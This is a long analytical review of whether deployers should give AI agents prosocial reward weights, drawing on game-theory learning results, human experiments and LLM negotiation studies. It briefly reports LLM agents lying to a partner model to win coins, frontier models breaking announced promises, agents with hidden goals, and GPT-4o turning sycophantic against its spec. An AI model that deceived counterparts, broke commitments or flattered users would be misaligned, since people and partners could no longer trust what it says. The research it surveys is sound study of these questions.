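Most research on payments between agents lets every agent make them. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* lets either player give the other 10 points along with its action. The gift doesn't depend on what the recipient does, so it can't change the recipient's best reply. In a single round, a selfish player always does better by keeping the points, and the paper proves that players give no gifts in equilibrium. Yet the option to give changed which outcomes learners reached. The table shows how often pairs reached joint hunting in 1,024 runs.

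| Lone hunter's payoff | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most in games where hunting alone carried the largest penalty. They slightly hurt results in the safest game, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. Gifts don't change the recipient's best reply, so the benefit must come from how the agents learn, which makes it hard to predict. These tests also don't show what happens when only one agent can give.

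Other methods learn how much to pay. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show that such payments can stop working when the rewards change. An earlier method, LIO, trains each agent to reward the others for useful actions. It produced cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation broke down when the experimenters rescaled the payoffs, even though the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 1.1-point payment above would also fail if all the payoffs were ten times as large, because the partner would then need more than 10 points to cooperate.

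Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, adjusts each agent's reward by the difference between the two agents' rewards. Suppose one agent defects and earns 5 while the other, a cooperator, has been earning 0. The defector reports its reward, and the cooperator replies with the difference, −5. After the adjustment, the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 5, so cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the adjustment by ten.

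In a symmetric game with two actions, this swap gives each agent the same utility as a selfless agent with α = 1. It works only if both agents take part, and a selfish partner that has earned 5 has no reason to report that reward and learn from 0 instead. DRIVE is therefore a protocol for a group that has agreed to use it, and a designer who controls only one agent can't impose it.

Giving is also hard to learn when agents can't see it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a task in which two agents each have a door to open but share a single key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. An agent that has used the key loses nothing by dropping it for the other. But the agents can't tell when the key has been left for them, and agents trained with each of the nine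 learning methods in the first test earned the shared reward less often than agents that moved at random. Simple policy gradient agents did better once they could see their own last action. The designs in this section that respond to a partner's help all depend on the agent noticing that help.

### How the designs compare

The table's shaping row uses the payoffs from Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments. The other rows use the running Stag Hunt example, where two selfish policy gradient learners end up hunting together from 22% of starting points, and the Prisoner's Dilemma example, where two selfish agents earn 1 each.

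| Design | Information needed | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prosociality (α = 0.5) | Partner's payoff | Joint hunting from 50% of starts | Designer gets 0 | High |
| Tit-for-tat | Partner's last move; in complex games, also its rewards and a simulator | Joint hunting from 67% of partner's starts if it counts later rewards, 33% if not | Designer gets 3 if partner counts later rewards, 1 if not | Low |
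| Enforcing equal payoffs | Both players' rewards and the state of the game | Not tested; can settle on foraging | Close to 3 if partner finds its best reply | Low, but a poor learner can hold both back |
| Shaping | From the partner's full policy (LOLA) to the agent's own experience (newest methods) | Designer's payoff rises from 1.30 to 3.96 | Designer's payoff rises from 1.00 to 3.96, partner's falls to 0.10 | Low against ordinary learners, uncertain against other shapers |
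| Conditional payments | Partner's action and payoffs, plus a way to pay | Partner always gains by hunting | Designer gets up to about 3.9 | Partner may hold out for more |

Plain prosociality is the simplest adequate choice when the designer is confident that the game is a Stag Hunt and that the partner will learn in time. The designer only has to change the agent's reward during training. The agent doesn't need a memory of past rounds, a simulator, a model of its partner or a way to make payments. If hunting alone doesn't lower the two agents' total payoff, an agent that weights both payoffs equally always hunts and a partner that learns will join it, so a more elaborate design would add little.

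If the game might be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer should add protection against a partner who cheats. Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional agent cooperates using a policy learned through prosocial training, so the designer can keep the prosocial policy. The agent also needs a selfish policy to fall back on and a way to measure how much the partner gains by cheating.

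## What do tests with people and language-model agents show?

Experiments with people and language models broadly support the theory, which assumes a partner that learns to do whatever earns it the most. Partners tend to take advantage of an agent's cooperation or return it, depending on which earns them more. But people don't always act this way. They often cooperate with strangers even when it leaves them worse off, and they may treat a machine differently from a person. Language models may have similar habits because they learn from human writing.

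Many of these experiments change only whether the partner thinks it is facing a machine. They show how people treat a cooperative machine, but not whether its designer would have earned more from a selfish one. Only a few experiments change how prosocial one agent is without changing its partner.

### How people treat a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which people played a single game for money with either another person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people did in the same game. In the first four experiments, participants learned that the agent was being developed to reason much as people do.

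One of the games was Trust. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the other three games, both players choose at the same time:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each gets 70 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. A lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets nothing.
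- **Chicken.** Each gets 70 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets 20.
- **Stag Hunt.** Each gets 100 if both cooperate. A defector always gets 50, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

The Trust game had 403 participants, and each of the other games had just over 200. The table gives the share of people who cooperated. The last two columns show what an agent known to be a machine would earn on average, given those shares and the game's payoffs.

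| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | AI's payoff if it cooperates | AI's payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (person moves second) | 75% | 34% | 24 | 30 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 25 | 55 |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 48 | 56 |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 80 | 50 |

The Stag Hunt is the only one of the four games in which the designer earns more from an agent that cooperates. In Trust, cooperating would also be the better choice if people treated the agent as they treat each other, because a cooperative agent would then earn 53 points on average instead of 24.

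Distrust doesn't explain why people cooperated less with the AI than with other people. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate and 79% expected a person to, yet far fewer returned the AI's cooperation than a person's. In the Stag Hunt, where a player who expects the other to hunt gains nothing by foraging, cooperation with the AI was only slightly lower, and the difference could be due to chance.

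Another game, played by 326 people, tested how people respond to pure kindness. The second player could risk its own payoff to help the first, knowing it could earn no more than by playing safe. The first player could then split four stars (worth 50 cents each) equally or keep them all. When the kind player was a person, 43% of first players shared, and when it was the AI, 22% did. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the other player was the AI.

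These people played only once, so the results show a partner's initial behavior but not how it learns. In this Stag Hunt, the hunting threshold is 1/2, and 80% of people hunted with the machine. A selfish agent with an accurate estimate of that rate would hunt too. Making the agent prosocial would help its designer only if the agent would otherwise estimate the rate to be below 1/2, or if the payoff for hunting alone was low enough to raise the threshold above 80%.

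### Country, disclosure and the person behind the machine

People's willingness to exploit machines varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with people (41%) and with the AI (42%). As second players in Trust, 66% returned a person's cooperation and 56% returned the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

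In Trust, the first player gains on average by cooperating if the chance of getting 70 points is above 3/7, or about 43%. The same trusting agent would average 39 points in Japan and 24 in the United States, compared with 30 for an agent that stopped at once. People who had exploited the AI also reported more guilt in Japan, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

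Americans might treat a machine better if a real person stood to lose. In *Algorithm exploitation*, the AI's points earned money only for an institution, if for anyone. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for a participant who received the resulting payoff. Of the 3,552 people in the study, 2,905 played the games. Players without AI support often made two choices, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

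They still cooperated less when ChatGPT decided. The cooperation rate fell from 56% to 49% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the Stag Hunt. The drop in the Stag Hunt is about the same size as in *Algorithm exploitation*, but this time almost 2,000 people made both choices, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The earlier experiment was probably too small to detect a drop of this size.

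Doubt about the AI can explain the drop in the Stag Hunt. A selfish wish to exploit it can't, because a player gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants considered the AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and someone who doubts that the partner will hunt has a good reason to forage. Over repeated rounds, an agent that hunts reliably could remove that doubt, as in the learning example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reliable cooperation would only show people that they can safely exploit the agent.

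Disclosure also affected how participants behaved. When they couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person. Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to the preferences of the person it represented did not remove the disadvantage.

How differently people treat artificial agents and other people depends on the kind of behaviour. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies. People were clearly less prosocial towards artificial agents, for example when deciding how much money to give away, with an average gap of 0.65 standard deviations across nine studies. In economic games where each player's result depended on the other's choice, the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations across 13 studies and could be due to chance. There was almost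 no gap in trust, as measured by people's behaviour.

A designer should therefore not count on people being generous to its agent. Their self-interest is a safer basis for cooperation, and it is enough in a Stag Hunt. But averages across games can obscure large differences, such as the one between Trust and the Stag Hunt in *Algorithm exploitation*.

### Fair agents did better than kind ones

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, came closer to the designer's problem by varying the agent's goals. They had 1,152 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with either other people or language-model agents. Each person played ten rounds, each with a new partner of the same kind, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. In the main setting, participants knew whether their partner was a machine.

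Each agent had one of three personas. The selfish agent pursued only its own payoff, and the cooperative agent tried to help the human. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the collective interest, slightly favouring its own. The personas were described in words rather than numerical weights, but the fair agent resembles one with a moderate α, and the cooperative agent resembles one with a high α.

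People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent, and less still with the selfish one. The cooperative agent always kept its promises to cooperate, while the fair agent sometimes broke them.

The fair agent must also have earned more than the cooperative one, because people cooperated with it more often and it sometimes gained by defecting. Whether it earned more than the selfish agent depends on the payoffs, because people cooperated with the selfish agent less often, but that agent defected more.

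People who played with fair agents expected other participants to cooperate with them too, and that expectation was the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated themselves. Those who played with cooperative agents were split between expecting others to exploit the agents and expecting others to cooperate in return. In LMU's press release about the 2021 experiments, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy similarly said that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what".

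Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents broke a few promises, but the agents also differed in their personas and messages, so it is harder to tell whether the broken promises themselves helped. A designer who just told a cooperative agent to break promises occasionally might not get the same result.

Conditional cooperation can also work with people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 participants. People cooperated less with a partner described as a bot, but bots that played tit-for-tat promoted cooperation, and the effect carried over to people's next human partner. Uncooperative bots had the opposite effect. The designer has no reason to count the spillover, because it affects strangers.

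### A few bots in a larger group

Tit-for-tat has less influence when each person deals with many others at once. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, but they could occasionally add or cut a connection.

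In groups without bots, the share of people cooperating fell from 65% to 36%. Adding 16 bots, each connected to one person, didn't stop the decline, whether the bots always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. This is probably because each person had about four human neighbours as well as the bot, so losing the bot's cooperation was a small punishment. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent had little influence in a fully connected network for a similar reason.

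Other bots always cooperated and also changed who was connected to whom, by giving their human neighbour an extra chance in each round to add or cut a connection.

| What the bot offered its neighbour | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to connect to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| A chance to add or cut a random connection | 67% | 68% |
| A chance to cut a connection to a defector | 60% | 79% |

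Helping people leave defectors worked best, and it still worked when people knew which neighbours were bots. Connecting defectors to cooperators made things worse because it gave the defectors more people to exploit. In a second experiment, a single bot with five connections used a mixed strategy based on these results, and it also helped. According to Karpus and colleagues, an earlier 2017 study by Shirado and Christakis also found that a few bots can help human groups.

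These successes are less encouraging for the designer than they look, because Shirado and Christakis measured how often people cooperated, not what a bot earned compared with a selfish bot in its place. Besides cooperating, the successful bots could give people extra chances to change partners, which is impossible in a fixed pair.

### A prosocial language model meets a selfish one

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test with language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with different goals, then paired the copies and reported what each one earned.

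In the main negotiation game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. A coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the roles vary from round to round. Each agent holds a rock, paper or scissors card that the other can't see, and the agent with the winning card is the one who values the coins more. The agents exchange messages and then each claims some of the coins. If they claim more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.

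Two selfish agents both claim everything, so each gets five coins per round. Those coins are worth 50 to the agent in half the rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 27.5. If the coins always go to the agent that values them more, each agent averages 50.

Piche and colleagues trained selfish agents by rewarding each for its own payoff, and prosocial agents by rewarding each for the sum of both agents' payoffs. They trained reciprocal agents with Advantage Alignment, the method from the previous section that makes an agent help or hurt its partner depending on how the game has gone. The table shows the designer's average payoff per round.

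| Designer's agent | Selfish partner | Prosocial partner | Reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Prosocial | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

When the partner is selfish, making the agent prosocial lowers the designer's payoff by 10 points per round and raises the partner's from 27.5 to 50.6, so their joint payoff rises from 55 to about 68. For every type of partner, the designer earns more with some other agent than with the prosocial one.

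The prosocial agent also lost more than its goal required. An agent that claimed every coin when it valued them more than its partner did, and none when it valued them less, would have averaged 25 against a partner that always claimed everything. That is only 2.5 less than a selfish agent. The prosocial agent averaged 17.5, so it must often have given up coins that were worth more to it than to its partner. It had trained only with another prosocial agent, which may have left it unprepared for a partner that always claimed everything.

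The reciprocal agent gave up only 1.3 points per round against a selfish partner and did well with a copy of itself. Its training was less reliable, since two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. Telling an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat was simpler and worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not produce robust cooperation in the negotiation games.

Unconditional cooperation had a similar result in a second negotiation game without messages. An agent programmed to let its partner have the items the partner valued more earned 68.3 against a greedy partner, which earned 141.7. Two greedy agents playing each other earned 82.5 each.

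All these pairings used agents that had finished training. Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against a partner that could not change. The new agent learned to cooperate with the reciprocal agent but to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model released in 2025. The new agent sometimes lied about which card won, and GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, believed it and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also from 2025, had a similar result. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the experiment shows how a model with cooperative habits can lose to a partner that trains against it.

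A language model can start out cooperative without prosocial training. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model that Piche and colleagues tested at first earned more than two greedy players would, then became greedy as it trained on its own reward. A partner's early cooperation is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave after its owner has trained it on its own reward.

A language model's promises don't reliably predict its moves either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in games where players announced their moves before choosing. When a model could gain by breaking its promise at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time on average. The rate was highest in games such as public goods games, where every profitable way of breaking a promise harms the group. In a Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to hunt gains nothing by breaking its own promise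 to hunt, so that promise should be more believable.

Partners built on different models may also behave differently. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models placed in a social dilemma were egoistic and others altruistic, and the split persisted when the prompts changed. The study covered whole populations of agents, so it doesn't show what one altruist would earn among egoists.

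Evidence from Stag Hunts is more limited. In the shaping experiment described in the previous section, a selfish agent led its partner to hunt, so the result doesn't show that prosociality helps. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the time of GPT-4 did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination. A partner that is bad at coordinating might fail to join a hunt even when joining would benefit it, though newer models may do better.

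### Bargaining for users

In a negotiation, an agent can lose by getting bad terms or by failing to reach a deal, and friendliness affects both. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations, with every agent facing every other. Another model scored each set of instructions on how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side.

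Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more points overall in the two negotiations with several issues, one between a landlord and a tenant and the other between a recruiter and a job candidate. But when they reached a deal in those negotiations, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they reached.

A warm agent therefore helps its user only if it gains more from extra deals than it loses through concessions. Suppose a deal creates 100 points and both sides get nothing if they don't agree. A cold agent that reaches a deal in 60% of negotiations and keeps 55 points from each deal averages 33 points per negotiation. A warm agent that reaches a deal in 80% and keeps 45 points averages 36. If the cold agent reached a deal in 70% instead, it would average 38.5 and outperform the warm agent.

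Every agent faced almost the same opponents, so comparing agents in the competition is close to changing one agent while keeping its opponents fixed. But people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth also differs from prosociality, because an agent can be polite while pursuing only its own payoff. A user might get most of the extra deals with such an agent, without telling it to value the other side's profit.

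An agent can also give away money because it negotiates badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied language models bargaining over supply contracts with private information. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. An agent that accepts such a contract may be a weak negotiator rather than a generous one, and making it more selfish may not fix the problem.

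An agent that works for one user can also benefit other people. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one version of the game, players could let the AI trade for them as a delegate. In others, it recommended moves or commented on the player's own plans.

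With delegates available, groups gained about 62% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 54% for earlier groups without AI. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer scored 0.218 on average, slightly higher than the 0.201 for those who did. Players in the earlier groups averaged 0.179.

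The pattern resembles the pricing example, where the partner gained more than the designer from the agent's restraint. But the delegates were not designed to be prosocial, and the players chose whether to use them, so better negotiators may have preferred to play on their own. All three players had access to the same kind of help. The experiment therefore can't show what a user would gain by being the only one with an agent, or by making that agent kinder.

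The study shows that users may not leave an agent's choices unchanged. Only 19% of participants preferred the delegate, while 44% preferred an adviser that recommended moves. When people asked the adviser for an offer, they changed its recommendation 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players who had a delegate available used it for only about half of their offers.

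## What follows for someone deploying a cooperative AI agent?

A firm about to deploy an agent usually has a rough idea of what each side wants and how long they will deal with each other. That can be enough to decide whether the agent should give any weight to its partner's payoff, even without a payoff table, which firms rarely have.

### Five questions for the deployer

1. **What kind of game is it?** Suppose both sides are cooperating. If neither would gain by deserting the other, the interaction resembles a Stag Hunt, and prosociality can help. If the partner would gain, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, a selfish partner will exploit an agent that always cooperates. If every gain for one side is a loss for the other, the interaction is a contest, and the agent should be selfish.
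2. **Does the partner adapt?** If the partner neither learns nor reacts, the agent should be selfish.
3. **How long will the pair interact?** In the running example, a deployer who expects the agent to hunt alone for six rounds should want a pairing of more than 18.
4. **Can the agent withdraw cooperation?** In a Stag Hunt, withdrawal only limits the losses. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that letting agents react to past play can't create a better outcome there, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the prospect of withdrawal is what gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.
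5. **Can the agent observe the partner's payoff?** If it has only the partner's word, the partner has a reason to exaggerate. An equal-weight agent will give up 1 point whenever it believes the partner gains more than 1, so a partner that would gain 0.2 can claim 3.

The first question may have different answers for different parts of one deal. Two firms might decide whether to connect their ordering systems, which is close to a Stag Hunt, and then haggle over a fee, which is a contest. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosociality can backfire if any part of a game is not a Stag Hunt. The deployer could make the agent prosocial when deciding whether to connect the systems and selfish when negotiating the fee.

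### When the agent can't tell which game it is in

Suppose an agent sometimes plays the Stag Hunt from the running example and sometimes the Prisoner's Dilemma, always with a selfish partner, and can't tell which game it is in. If half of the contested starts in the Stag Hunt end in joint hunting, two selfish agents hunt together in that game with probability 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 1/3. If the designer's agent instead weights its own and its partner's payoffs equally, the probability is 2/9 + ½ × 5/9 = 1/2.

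Joint hunting pays the designer 1 point more per round than joint foraging, so the prosocial agent gains 1/6 of a point per round in the average Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it loses 1 point per round. If s is the share of encounters that are Stag Hunts, prosociality pays when

s × 1/6 > (1 − s) × 1

So s must be above 6/7, or about 86%. If the other game is Chicken, where the designer loses 1.5, s must be above 90%.

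The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Under the two gradual learning rules discussed earlier, the gain from prosociality in the Stag Hunt is somewhat larger, and the share of encounters that must be Stag Hunts for prosociality to benefit the designer falls to about 80%. In Panageas and Piliouras's Stag Hunt, joint hunting yields 5, joint foraging yields 2, and an equal-weight agent always brings a learning partner to hunt. Prosociality raises the designer's expected payoff there from 3 to 5, so it benefits the designer overall if more than one encounter in three is a Stag Hunt.

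A smaller weight can avoid the trade-off. In the running Stag Hunt example, under the same assumption, the designer gains α/3 per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent still defects as long as α is below 0.2, so the designer loses nothing. With α = 0.19, the designer therefore gains about 0.06 points per round in the Stag Hunt without losing any in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however rare Stag Hunts are.

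The safe range of α depends on the dilemma. An agent will do a favour that lowers its own payoff by x and raises its partner's by y once α reaches x/(x + y). If the favour lowers its payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 19, even α = 0.05 makes the agent exploitable. Chicken has no safe range. At α = 0.2, if its contested starts split evenly between the two outcomes, the designer's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.05.

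The agent may also be able to work out which game it is in. In a symmetric game, it can compare its own rewards for defecting and cooperating in rounds when its partner cooperated. If defecting earned more, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma (5 against 3), its partner also gains by defecting when the agent cooperates. If defecting earned less, as in the Stag Hunt (1 against 2), its partner has no such temptation. The test fails if the partner never cooperates, because the agent then never sees these rewards.

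Such a test has to be quite accurate. Suppose the agent is prosocial only when the test indicates a Stag Hunt, and the test is equally reliable in both games. If half of all encounters are Stag Hunts, the test must be right more than 86% of the time for an equal-weight agent to be worthwhile. If only a fifth are, it must be right more than 96% of the time.

### Stopping after a few losses

An equal-weight agent eventually gives up hunting alone, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it never stops cooperating. The designer can add a rule that makes it stop, such as playing selfishly for the rest of the pairing after six rounds of cooperating alone.

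To see the effect over 100 rounds, divide the Stag Hunts according to the probabilities above:

- In a third of them, the pair would have hunted anyway, and prosociality changes nothing.
- In a sixth, prosociality makes the difference. Suppose the partner joins after six rounds, as in the earlier learning example. The designer ends up 82 points ahead.
- In the remaining half, suppose the agent hunts alone for six rounds and gives up. The designer loses 12 points.

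The average gain is 82/6 − 12/2, or about 7.7 points per Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent without the rule loses 100 points to a partner that always defects, and an agent with the rule loses 6. The table gives the share of Stag Hunts at which each agent's gains begin to exceed its losses.

| Rounds per pairing | Average gain per Stag Hunt | Share needed without the rule | Share needed with the rule |
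|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.7 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 100 | 7.7 | 93% | 44% |
| 200 | 24.3 | 89% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 157.7 | 86% | 4% |

The rule holds losses in the Prisoner's Dilemma at 6 points, while the gains from hunting grow with the length of the pairing. Without the rule, those losses grow too, so the required share never falls below 6/7. Neither agent is worth deploying in short pairings, because the early losses in the Stag Hunt outweigh the later gains.

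The limit has to suit how quickly the partner learns. If the agent in the learning example stopped cooperating after five rounds, just before its partner started, the designer would lose 10 points and gain nothing. A partner that can return under a new name is a separate problem, because it gets six more rounds of unreturned cooperation each time.

The rule can also change the behaviour of a partner that looks ahead. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a partner would earn 300 points by always cooperating and only 124 by always defecting. It could earn slightly more by making five unpunished defections first and then cooperating, but the designer would still earn far more than from mutual defection.

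### What developers tell their agents about the other side

Many deployers build on a language model that another company trained. That company's rules about outsiders affect how the agent treats its partner, even before the deployer adds any instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude acts for what Anthropic calls its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should also care about other people's wellbeing, but it doesn't work for them. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests".

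The same division applies when the other side uses an AI agent, which could be another copy of Claude. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, need not follow its instructions, and can treat it with suspicion if it turns hostile. Like tit-for-tat, this approach depends on how the other agent behaves, but it concerns trust and manners more than payoffs.

Being considerate limits what an agent may do to get a good deal, whereas representing someone means giving weight to their payoff. Suppose an agent is selling a used machine for a user who would accept $600. The buyer has offered $700 but would pay up to $1,000. The agent could hold out for $900, but it would be equally likely to get that price or lose the sale.

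| Agent's choice | User's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $700 | $100 | $300 | $400 |
| Hold out for $900 | $150 | $50 | $200 |

An agent that represents only the user holds out, and if it is also considerate, it does so without inventing a rival bidder. An equal-weight agent accepts $700, because the joint gain is $400 at any price and holding out puts that gain at risk. An agent with α = 0.25 would hold out only if it thought the chance of success was above 60%, compared with one-third for a selfish agent.

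Lawyers face a similar question about how far to go for a client. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* notes that several legal doctrines limit zealous advocacy to protect non-clients or the public. It asks whether lawyers owe loyalty to their clients within those limits, or owe a duty to more than one principal. Anthropic's rule for negotiations is closer to loyalty within limits.

OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", while also aiming to prevent serious harm to others. The company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimization, honesty and transparency,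 human agency, and care.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example close to a negotiation. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. As in Anthropic's rule, honesty limits what the agent can do for its user, but the example includes no requirement that the agent value the airline's revenue.

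Other examples are about protecting people outside the conversation. When ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation for a user's friend who has recently stopped drinking, it should plan a suitable outing without mentioning the friend's sobriety.

OpenAI also discourages models from deciding for themselves what is best for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". An agent that quietly gave up its user's money to raise the joint total would seem to go against this. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution, but on this point the two approaches lead to similar behaviour.

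Users can relax some of OpenAI's protections. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. Mowshowitz notes that this principle previously had the highest level of authority, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. The update also added guidance on following relevant social norms.

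A deployer who wants a prosocial agent should therefore ask for one explicitly and state how much it may lose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope, including agreed costs. In an example that Clubic describes, ChatGPT proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip, and may not exceed either even if doing so would benefit the user. The same kind of agreement could limit how many rounds an agent cooperates when the other agent does not.

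Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited this. Language models can also cooperate without being told to, so a deployer should test the agent against a selfish partner and measure what the agent's own side earns.

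### The user's deal and the joint total

In the sale of the machine, holding out earns the user $50 more on average but lowers the joint total by $200. A regulator, or a developer that cares about both sides, would prefer the agent to accept the offer. Anthropic wants people to use Claude for tasks that are good for both its principals and society, and its rules address serious conflicts between the two. For example, Claude should not follow a business's instructions over a user's if this would cause significant harm to third parties, but the harm from an ordinary hard bargain is well below that level.

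Economists call the gap between what a principal wants and what its agent delivers agency loss. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents with hidden goals. If a developer makes an agent prosocial against the user's wishes, the user suffers the same kind of loss, $50 in this example. Someone could compensate the user, since the joint total rises by $200.

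**The partner could pay.** At a price of $775, the user would gain $175 and the buyer $225, so both would do better than if the agent held out. But to find such a price, the two sides need some idea of each other's limits, and each has a reason to hide its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one equal-weight agent lowers its designer's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, so the partner could compensate the designer and still gain. The partner has no reason to pay an agent that cooperates anyway, so the designer would have to make cooperation depend on the payment.

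A developer whose model runs many agents could serve its customers better by making all of those agents prosocial. Suppose one company's model runs a share m of all agents, all the other agents are selfish, and agents meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the company makes every copy equal-weight, each customer earns 3 against another copy and 0 against anyone else, for an average of 3m. If every copy is selfish, each customer earns 1. The company's customers therefore do better with equal-weight copies when m is above one-third.

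Each customer would still prefer to be the only one with a selfish copy. At m = 1/2, a customer with a prosocial copy averages 1.5 points, and one who switched to a selfish copy would average 3. The company could refuse to let customers switch, or offer those who keep the prosocial copy a discount worth at least 1.5 points per round. It has more to gain from keeping copies prosocial than the designer of a single agent does, because it controls both sides of some encounters.

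**A regulator could change the payoffs.** Rauba and colleagues note that a government agency can change the rules of a game or compensate an agent. They illustrate outcome-based payment with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard an employee works. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A regulator that can't inspect an agent's prosociality weight could similarly base payments or fines on the agent's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting would make even selfish agents cooperate. Each would earn 3 without paying the fine, and no user would need compensation.

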